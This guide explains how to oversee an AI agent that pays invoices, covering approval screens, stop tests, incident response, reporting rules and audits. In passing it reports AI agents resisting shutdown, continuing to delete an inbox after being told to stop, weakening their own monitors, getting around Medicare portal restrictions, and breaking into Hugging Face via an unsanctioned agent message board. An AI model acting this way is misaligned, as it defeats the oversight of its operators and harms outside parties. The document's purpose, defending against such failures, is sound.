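Many people avoid permission prompts altogether. In a survey of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' failures with files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without any prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent start with permission checks bypassed. The invoice firm should check whether approvers can create rules that answer prompts automatically, and whether any have done so.

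Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's usage data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used one of its own models to rate both complexity and human involvement.

#### What the screen shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better screen helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. After reading a malicious note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

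Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
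| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but the uncertainty ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Organising them this way made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both of the fuller screens led to seven wrong approvals out of 30. Far fewer than half of an accounts department's requests are fraudulent, so its approvers will be less alert than these volunteers. Still, the extra reading adds only about seven minutes a day for 25 requests, which take about 14 minutes at 33 seconds each, compared with seven for the short description.

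A good screen can't help reviewers with cases that the trigger misses. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply the facts caught 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and reviewers with the best screen refused 75.8% of unsafe requests. If both rates held in one system, and missed violations never reached a reviewer, people would stop about 68% of violations.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the team's earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a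 reasonable process. Each study had only 12 participants. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent. Warnings worked best when they interrupted people and were easy to check, which supports the firm's choice to show the supplier's old phone number on the approver's screen.

All these percentages were measured on other people doing different work. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, so the firm would learn more about its own approvers from 60 planted payments.

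### Whether the stop takes effect

If an agent acts every 4 seconds and a stop takes 40 seconds to take effect, the agent takes ten more steps. If the invoice agent is working through the morning's post in 20 parallel sessions, it takes 200 more. At 25 steps per invoice, that is enough to make about eight payments without any approval, worth up to €40,000 in total.

The time before anyone presses the stop button usually matters more than the time the stop itself takes. Suppose the alarm takes one minute, the person takes five minutes to decide, and the stop takes 40 seconds. At four seconds per step, each session takes 100 steps after the first wrong one, and cutting the stop to 10 seconds would prevent fewer than eight of them. Anthropic's coding agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes or hands back to the user, so a person who has to notice a problem first will often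 be too late. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Where people are too slow to intervene, software has to hold the action until someone has checked it, as the payment gate does. When Hossain and colleagues set their monitor to block actions automatically, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

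The firm should use the test bank's log to measure how long the agent takes to stop, because the harness's message that the agent has stopped shows only that the harness received the command. The tester should press stop during a busy hour, then check whether any helper is still running, whether the timer restarts the agent the next morning, and whether the bank still accepts the old credential.

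In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop procedure must work without the agent's cooperation. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it can ignore the instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

A good test replaces the model with a simple script that ignores every message and keeps ordering payments. If the payments end anyway, the stop works without the agent's help. The script should also try every other tool and password the agent can reach, because agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. TechRadar's article says that agents have weakened their own monitors, so the script should try to switch off the alarm as well.

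### Whether the resulting state is safe

Stopping the invoice agent is dangerous after the bank accepts a payment and before the agent marks the invoice as paid. If that gap is one of 25 steps, a stop at a random step has a 4% chance of hitting it, and 20 random stops have a 44% chance of all missing it. The tester should therefore stop the agent at each of the 25 steps. After each stop, staff compare the books with the test bank's records, account for every payment and restart the agent to see whether it pays anyone twice.

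Stopping an agent can't undo all harm, and *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks work when an agent's actions are irreversible. Although the firm can't test whether a bank would recover money from a real fraudster, it can test whether the treasury desk reaches the right person at the bank within 15 minutes on a Friday evening.

The firm also has to manage without the agent for a while. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends planning before deployment how to contain the system in the meantime. If staff took ten minutes per invoice, 400 invoices a day would take 67 hours of work, so the plan has to specify which suppliers the firm pays first. Until staff have tried working without the agent for a day, the person at the stop button will worry about the backlog and may hesitate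 to press it.

### Exercises, drills and unannounced tests

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident. Brennen describes a 60-minute role play about a fictional AI system. At the invoice firm, the exercise leader might say that it is 15:40 on a Friday and the bank has just called to report that three suppliers' new accounts belong to the same person. The group may discover that only the head of finance can lift a pause and that she is on holiday. The exercise costs little and is good for finding such gaps, but it doesn't test the software, and people tend to describe what they should do rather than what they would do.

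In a live drill, staff use the real controls at an announced time. This can reveal problems such as an expired password or a timer that restarts the agent. But staff are likely to respond faster than they would in a real incident, because they are expecting the alarm. A drill on a copy of the system may miss connections that exist only in the live one. Matthew Rogers of CISA made a similar point about infrastructure operators' recovery plans, as MeriTalk reported in September. He warned that short, isolated tests can suggest everything works when a test of the whole system would reveal problems, though he also advised starting small.

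Unannounced tests, such as the planted payments, are the best measure of attention on an ordinary day. They have to be harmless, so they rarely resemble a complicated incident, and regular approvers may learn to recognise them. An approver might also mistake a real fraud for a test, so the firm should tell approvers to treat every suspicious payment as real. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when, and managers should see only team-level results. The tests may also serve as training. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the participants who perceived the risks said they had become more cautious after experiencing the simulated attacks, although people who say this may not act more cautiously.

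Attackers and agents may find weaknesses that none of these exercises cover. The US agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI attackers only where they couldn't harm critical systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. The firm could connect a copy of its gate to a test bank and let an AI agent try to get a payment past the gate.

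### What forces a retest

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All four parts |
| New tool | Trigger, stop and resulting state |
| Higher limit or wider permission | Trigger and person |
| New screen, new approver or many more requests | Person |
| New accounting software or bank connection | Stop and resulting state |

A new model affects every part of the intervention procedure because it may take more steps a minute, start helpers more often or word its requests more persuasively. The supplier may change the model without asking the firm. The harness can compare the model name in each decision record with the last one the firm tested and alert someone when they differ.

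A procedure also needs retesting after a repair. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's automated check, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The invoice firm should rerun its old cases after every repair and hide some cases from the engineers who make the repairs.

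*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements only when data show that an agent performs reliably. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guide from the six cybersecurity agencies similarly advises firms to deploy agents in stages and keep reassessing them as threats change. Before raising the €5,000 limit to €10,000, the firm should look at what approvers found in payments between those amounts, since nobody will review most of them afterwards.

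People change even when the software stays the same, so the firm should keep planting about 60 payments a quarter. A worse quarter may be bad luck. If the approver's miss rate has not changed and she misses three planted payments over two quarters, all three will fall in the later quarter about 12% of the time. If she misses five, all five will fall in the later quarter only about 3% of the time. If that happens, the firm should look at her workload and the screen she uses before blaming her.

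After an incident, the firm should also replay the incident in a copy of the system before restarting the agent. If a supplier withdraws an old model before the firm can finish testing the new one, the agent can prepare payments and staff can send the urgent ones until the tests are complete.

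## Using the records in incident response and reporting

The €18,400 payment of 6 October went out with an approval, and the bank accepted it. Suppose that on 20 October the supplier's bookkeeper phones to ask why the invoice is still unpaid. The firm has to start looking for the money and stopping similar payments before it knows what kind of incident this is. It also has to decide whether the agent can keep working and whom to tell.

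NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the general US guidance on incident response, treats it as part of everyday risk management rather than a separate emergency routine. In October 2026, three US agencies adapted that guidance to AI agents.

### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. Searches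 for US guidance should include both terms, because Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, still used "AI".

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they add that the practices may also apply to deployers. The invoice firm has no model weights to protect, but it can use most of the other practices.

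| Stage | Practices | What the invoice firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff readiness | The payment gate, severity levels, a contact for outsiders who notice a problem |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Refusals, checks not run, a daily comparison with the bank statement |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down activity | Task identifier, inputs, the approver's screen, a list of the agent's credentials |
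| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restart | Versions of the model, instructions and tools; test results |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Times, result, cause, who lost what |

Most of this is established security practice put into a new checklist, though the assumption that agents will often find gaps in the controls is less familiar.

### What counts as a control incident

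The agencies' definition of a control incident has three parts:

- one or more agents take significant actions;
- neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

A control incident can involve a breach of explicit or implicit policies, and it doesn't require harm to anyone outside the firm. If the invoice agent paid a supplier after the approver had refused, the payment could be a control incident even if the firm owed the money.

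A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try a second route to the bank after a refusal and find that route blocked.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both. NIST, NSA and CISA also give examples of control incidents outside computer security, including unauthorised financial transactions.

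NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October and described control incidents more loosely than the document does, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. This description doesn't require the agent to have compromised a control, so a payment to a fraudster fits it but may not fit the document's definition. A contract that requires a supplier to report "control incidents" should therefore include the document's full definition.

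The agencies advise organisations to score incidents by severity, but leave a common scoring method for future work. The invoice firm can write its own scale and could, for example, rate any failure of the payment gate as serious, whatever the amount.

### Objections to the definition and the monitoring

Prompt injection means planting text in something an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so prompt injection cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. TechRadar's article calls this a blind spot.

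There is a reasonable case for the distinction, because an agent that ignores a refusal on its own initiative has a different fault from one that obeys a forged email, and the repair will probably differ too. A payment made on injected instructions can still be a cybersecurity incident, for which guidance already exists. But the firm cannot tell the two apart at first, and in either case it needs to hold payments and save the evidence. It should open the same kind of file for both and classify the incident later. Published counts also need care, because a developer that counts only control incidents will report fewer failures than its customers experience.

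The second objection is that the document's main advice is for organisations training or evaluating agents, not for the victims of unauthorised actions. TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of such actions by agents between July and October, and in about half of them the actions reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

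This is only partly fair. The agencies ask developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. According to National Law Review, they also ask developers to notify everyone whose systems the agents exploited, including those whose systems were used only to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. But they give little advice on what a victim should do before being notified.

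The objection about identity logs is stronger. The practices recommend monitoring four layers, the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but omit the identity layer, which records sign-ins, access tokens and permissions. For the invoice firm, this would include the bank's record of which credential was used to order a payment. The agencies advise revoking credentials after an incident and refer to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. But a firm that monitored only those four layers could miss someone using a copied credential from elsewhere.

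### Detection in three incidents of 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes three incidents with very different response times. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

In the second, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. This is a good argument for the outside reporting channel, because a victim can often tell that someone broke in but not whose agent it was.

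The third was slower. An OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines when it ran into access restrictions on Australia's Medicare portal. It got around them and opened non-public files on 18 June. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those two dates do not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access and how much came after. An incident file needs to record separately when the event happened, when someone detected it, when the firm understood it and when the firm notified each affected party. Nobody could tell from a single "incident date" whether to improve the monitoring or the notification.

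The portal case also shows a use for records of refusals. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent whose request is blocked should not start looking for another route without anyone seeing the change. If each refusal carries a task identifier, software can look for later actions in the same task that have the same target. At the invoice firm, the software would raise an alarm if the agent proposed any payment to an account the approver had already ruled out.

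Such a rule depends on timely data. CISA warns, according to Help Net Security, that even a fully connected log can be useless if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. If the firm receives its bank statement the next morning, its daily comparison can't catch a payment the same day. In the €18,400 case even a prompt statement wouldn't have helped, because the payment matched an approval. The firm learned of the problem from the supplier's phone call, so whoever answered had to know where to report it.

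### Preserving the evidence

The firm suspends deletion of everything connected with the payment, as its storage plan requires. The agencies list more specific things to preserve, as far as the investigation needs them:

- model weights and intermediate checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model during training;
- the environments in which the agents ran;
- sandbox and network logs;
- rejected actions and tool calls;
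- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which someone can reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning.

The invoice firm can save its own environment and logs, but only the model's supplier can save the weights. The firm should ask the supplier to keep `model-a-2026-09-14` available, and its contract should already give it the right to this. Even then, a later rerun is a poor replacement for the original trace, because AI incidents are hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of this difficulty.

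The Hugging Face investigation shows what investigators can learn from good records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI could also trace the agents' path from an internal service to the internet and then to outside systems.

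METR's August report also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. That conclusion deserves less confidence than the counts, because an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives.

The board is also a reason to preserve whole environments. A firm that saved only the communication channels it had set up would have lost these messages.

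Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, so investigators will use AI to search them. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. CISA's logging guidance treats AI output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events. An AI-written timeline of the invoice case should link each line to the original entry so that people can check it.

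The National Law Review article notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to involve counsel in planning investigations, and to reconcile the evidence list with deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident happens.

### Shutting down the right agents

The agencies recommend shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. Staff then revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close hidden ways back in. The Vanguard USA adds that the shutdown policy should cover cases where controls fail, or where monitors go down or are tampered with. An agent that has done nothing wrong may therefore have to stop because nobody can see what it is doing.

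The invoice firm could write these rules into its gate:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The monitor sends no signal for two minutes | Hold all payments; let the agent keep matching invoices |
| The agent tries to pay an account that an approver ruled out | End that invoice's session and alert the head of finance |
| The bank reports a payment without an authorisation record | Withdraw the agent's bank credential and pause every session |

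Each response has drawbacks, and the last could delay hundreds of payments, but a few hours' delay is easier to correct than a fraud.

To find "similar" agents, the firm can search `model` and `settings` in the decision records for every session with the same model, instructions and tools. In the €18,400 case, it would be more useful to search for every payment since September that relied on new bank details from an email. If that search finds 12 suppliers, the firm can hold payments to those 12 and keep paying the rest.

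AI-IRS, the AI incident response framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute, similarly warns that an organisation that can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. It therefore proposes evaluating AI systems on observability (whether people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). The framework assumes that incidents are inevitable, so prevention alone is not enough.

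Responders can also stop too little. An agent can act through several connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it from using the rest. Participants in the NIST workshop discussed containment based on the agent's permissions instead. At the invoice firm, this means withdrawing the agent's access to the bank, the accounting system and the checking service together. The firm can only do this if someone has kept a list of all three.

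### Checks before restart

Before an agent resumes, the agencies want its operator to rebuild it from verified versions of the model, harness and tool settings, and to fix or report any weaknesses the agent exploited. The operator then checks that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls work. Someone also has to show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

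The invoice firm can run a simple replay by sending the 6 October request through a copy of the gate under the new procedure. The approver's screen should show that the account is a day old, and the gate should refuse an approval until someone has called the old number. Staff should then try €4,900 and a different supplier, because a repair that works only for the original payment would be nearly useless.

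The firm also records who approved the restart and what risk remains. The agencies advise organisations to start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with that risk. Here, the head of finance might accept the risk that a fraudster who controls both the supplier's mailbox and phone line could still succeed.

Model developers have an extra problem when an incident happens during training, because a careless correction might reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to do the same thing less visibly. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which would avoid both, but developers still have to find a method for it.

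### Planned guidance and machine-readable playbooks

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced Internal Report 8621, which summarises a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST may split its AI additions to the incident response guidance into Part A, which would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B, which would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A case like the €18,400 payment could fall under either part, depending on its cause.

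Nelson's (2026) slides from the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguish the roles AI can play, such as the victim of an attack or a tool for deceiving people. A field for the AI's role would be useful in any incident report. In the invoice case, the agent was probably one of those deceived.

NIST also plans to examine its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, and may extend it to cover model life-cycle events, the origin of data, and forensic evidence. The workshop participants wanted common formats for incident reports and stronger contract terms on notification. These are only plans and participants' views, so the invoice firm still has to choose its own fields.

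The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published an AI incident response framework with playbooks, which are lists of response steps, in a machine-readable format called CACAO. Each step in CACAO specifies an action, who or what performs it, and which step comes next, so security software can run some steps and send others to a person. The framework focuses on attacks against AI systems, including prompt injection, so it helps with cases outside the US definition of a control incident.

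For a suspicious change to a supplier's bank details, the invoice firm's playbook could include holding payments to the supplier, saving the trace, asking treasury to contact the bank and waiting for the head of finance. Software could do the first two steps in seconds, but it could hold payments to the wrong supplier just as quickly, so the firm should test the playbook as it tests the rest of the intervention procedure.

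AI-IRS is less prescriptive, and Japan AISI states that it is not a list of best practices. Its intended readers are organisations that deploy and operate AI systems, including their senior managers and response teams. The invoice firm fits this audience better than the audience for the US practices, but it would have to turn the general criteria into its own rules.

### Who must report, and by when

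The US practices create no legal duty to report, but several other texts do, or set out how to meet one.

| Text | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days as a rule; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
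| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
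| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Before it informs the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who repairs a screening agent the same evening, without keeping the old version, could therefore put the provider in breach. Under the code, signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

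The reporting thresholds differ more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might meet neither threshold. The EU code includes cyberattacks among its cybersecurity breaches, so the same event would be more likely to require a report under the code, within five days.

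The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can take months to notice one and still report it on time. A longer list of reportable events would not fix this serious weakness. If a 15-day deadline had instead started with the access to the Medicare portal on 18 June, it would have ended on 3 July, 69 days before Services Australia received notice.

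All four texts also direct the report to a public authority. A victim has to rely on other laws, a contract or the developer's willingness to follow the voluntary practices. Once a developer has met its legal duties, the US agencies invite it to send NIST and NSA details of control incidents and near-misses, especially what the agents did without permission and why. They also advise telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

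#### The OECD's common fields

Different authorities ask for different reports on the same event. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes 29 criteria that countries could share, including information about the incident itself, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the task.

A decision record can provide facts about the model, the task and the inputs, but not about the harm, because the gate writes its last entry when the bank accepts the payment, two weeks before the supplier notices the missing money. Someone needs to add what happened outside the system to the incident report and keep those additions separate from the original record.

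### The report on the €18,400

On 20 October the firm first asks its bank to recall the money, though after 14 days this will probably fail. It then fills in the report:

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The firm paid €18,400 to an account ending 4471 | `action`, `result` |
| When did it happen? | 6 October, 10:27:03 UTC | `result` |
| When did the firm find out? | 20 October | Note of the supplier's call |
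| Who suffered harm? | The firm lost the money; the supplier is still unpaid | Bank and supplier |
| Which system was involved? | Invoice agent 3.2 with `model-a-2026-09-14` and instructions `ap-rules-v41` | `agent`, `model`, `settings` |
| What did the agent rely on? | An email and confirmation C-7731, both traceable to one mailbox | `relies_on`, the checking service's records |
| Which checks failed or were missing? | Nobody called the old number | `checks` |
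| What did the approver see? | Supplier, amount, account and order match, but not the account's age | `review` |
| Did the payment have permission? | Yes, through a single-use approval code | `authorisation` |
| What can anyone still do? | Ask the bank for a recall; treasury is the contact | `can_undo` |
| What was the cause? | Probably a fraudster in the supplier's mailbox, and a screen that hid the warning sign | Investigators' conclusion |
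| What has changed? | Approval now requires a call to the old number | New procedure and replay |

The report goes to the bank, the police, the insurer and the supplier, whose mailbox the fraudster may still control. The firm also needs to tell the checking service, which may have confirmed other accounts in the same way. Probably none of the four AI reporting texts applies, because the agent is unlikely to be high-risk and the firm does not develop models. If the fraudster had broken into the firm's own mailbox instead, EU data-protection law could require the firm to report the breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours.

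The `authorisation` field determines whether this was a control incident. Its status is "used", and the payment gate enforced it. The agent asked for permission, and the money left only after a person with enough authority gave it. The oversight was poor, but the agent did not bypass it. Under the US definition, this was fraud, not a control incident.

Different entries would lead to different answers:

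| `authorisation` | What happened next | What the inputs show | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | The bank accepted the payment | A forged email | Fraud |
| Refused or expired | The agent paid by another route | No outside instruction | Control incident |
| Refused or expired | The agent paid by another route | An email telling it to do so | Cybersecurity incident |
| Refused or expired | The agent tried another route and the gate blocked it | No outside instruction | Near-miss |

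The second and third rows have the same authorisation and payment, so an investigator needs the original email, not just its hash, to tell them apart.

The missing phone call could also change the answer. The rules of 6 October recommended the call, but the gate did not require it. If `ap-rules-v41` had forbidden the agent to request payment before the call, the agent would have broken an explicit policy, and the firm would have good reason to treat the case as a control incident despite the approval. The firm therefore has to keep the full text of version 41 as well as its number.

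## Judging whether a deployment conforms

The firm already knew something had gone wrong when it investigated the €18,400 payment. An auditor, buyer or regulator usually has no known failure to start from, and has to judge whether the whole deployment works as its owner claims.

The owner therefore has to make a claim that someone could disprove. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard form for this claim. The claim covers a deployed agent, including its model version, harness, tools, credentials and owner. A supplier's assurance about the product is not enough, because the same product is far more dangerous with a bank credential than with read-only access. The owner states how much the agent does alone, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

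The invoice firm could claim that its agent can pay each supplier up to €5,000 in total over seven days without human approval, that the agent cannot edit bank details, and that the payment gate holds every other payment until a named person responds. An auditor can test each of these claims. The AI Act's duties also apply to a high-risk system such as the screening agent.

### An order of work

#### Pick past actions at random

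The auditor, not the firm, should choose the sample and should draw it from the bank's list of payments, because a sample of the gate's records would miss any payment the gate never recorded.

In six months the firm handles about 52,000 invoices. A simple random sample of 60 would contain only about three large ones, so the auditor draws 60 from the payments an approver saw and 60 from the rest. If all 60 in a group pass, the failure rate in that group is probably below 5%, by the same arithmetic as for planted payments. Refused and expired requests never reach the bank, so the auditor samples them from the gate's log and compares them with the records of the system that delivers messages to approvers.

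Sampling every agent is impractical where staff build their own. BNY, a bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate claim for the platform that sets a limit on what any agent built on it can do. If a single agent exceeds that limit, the platform claim is disproved, and the claims for all agents that rely on it are void.

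#### Rebuild each action from its records

The auditor works from the records alone, without help from the staff, who may misremember or have left by the time of a real investigation. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five questions to answer for each action:

- What happened?
- In what context?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Who was responsible?
- Can anyone trust the evidence?

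An action can appear in the log and still fail the first question, for instance if the log records a database query but not its arguments or result. Context is also easy to lose. A log may show that an agent sent an email with a person's approval, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version.

The question about compliance can be answered yes, no or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the system logged. The firm's new procedure requires a call to the old number before anyone approves a payment to a changed account. If the gate did not record these calls, compliance would be undecidable for every such payment. The auditor should report undecidable cases separately, because the firm will be tempted to count them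 as passes.

The auditor has to apply the rules in force on the day of the payment, so the 6 October payment complied even though it would violate the new procedure.

Two small studies suggest how much the quality of the record matters. *Brain API* (2026) compared two records using six questions that an auditor might have about a request. The project's own decision record contained the answers to all six, while an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests contained the answers to two. The size of the gap means little because the developers chose the questions and designed the decision record, but the test did show that the log omitted the options the system had chosen between. In a synthetic study, *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), diagnosis of failures never succeeded without logs of inputs and outputs, but it succeeded in 37% of cases with partial logs and 79% with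 complete ones. An auditor should therefore expect some failures to remain unexplained even when the logs are complete.

#### Compare with the receiving systems' logs

The auditor should get the bank's log directly from the bank, or watch someone download it. Software can compare all 52,000 invoices, so the auditor need not rely on the sample. As in the firm's own daily comparison, a bank payment without an authorisation record needs an explanation, and so does a record of a completed payment that the bank never received. For the screening agent, the mail server's log would show which rejections were sent.

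When several agents share a task, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping their records coherent. The auditor should start by asking who that operator is, because there may be none for the work shared by the invoice firm and the outside checking service.

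#### Ask for proof that the stop and the approval step were tested

The firm should be able to produce its pass marks and the date it wrote them, the full test results, including misses, and the test bank's log of the last payment after each stop. The auditor compares the model and tool versions in those results with those in last week's decision records.

The auditor then picks a moment and watches someone stop a test copy. Inspecting the running configuration also helps, because Hsu and colleagues treat a control that is documented but missing from the running system as enough to disprove the claim.

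They distinguish three levels of assurance. A claim is "asserted" when it rests on the institution's own evidence, "validated" when the institution has tested the deployment in its own environment, and "verified" when a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests. A buyer should ask which level a supplier has reached. The distinction matters because firms usually check their own compliance. At a workshop for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a participant asked how anyone could trust such checks when so many fail.

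### A checklist of gaps

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), by Driouich, Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus, lists typical ways systems fall short of the AI Act. Its five logging gaps and five oversight gaps make a useful checklist, shown here with questions for the invoice firm.

| Code | Gap | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| L-G1 | The log omits required kinds of event | Does it include refusals and expired requests? |
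| L-G2 | Fields are missing, or entries do not link to inputs and outputs | Can you get from this payment to the email behind it? |
| L-G3 | The firm keeps logs for less than six months | Can you open a record from almost six months ago? |
| L-G4 | People log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | Does anyone type in entries or discard some? |
| L-G5 | Logs do not identify the system's version | Which model and instructions produced this payment? |
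| H-G1 | Oversight measures are absent or only partly in use | Does every payment pass through the gate? |
| H-G2 | No interface lets people understand and intervene | Does the screen show the account's age? |
| H-G3 | People cannot disregard, override and reverse outputs in time | Can an approver refuse one payment, and who can recall it? |
| H-G4 | Nobody receives an automatic alert | Who hears about a waiting payment, and how soon? |
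| H-G5 | Overseers know too little about the system | Can the approver name a mistake the agent often makes? |

For L-G2, the paper treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and risk flags. The list is the paper's interpretation of Article 12, not the article's wording. The checklist does not include a gap for alterable logs or an untested stop, so it cannot replace the comparison with the bank or the proof of testing.

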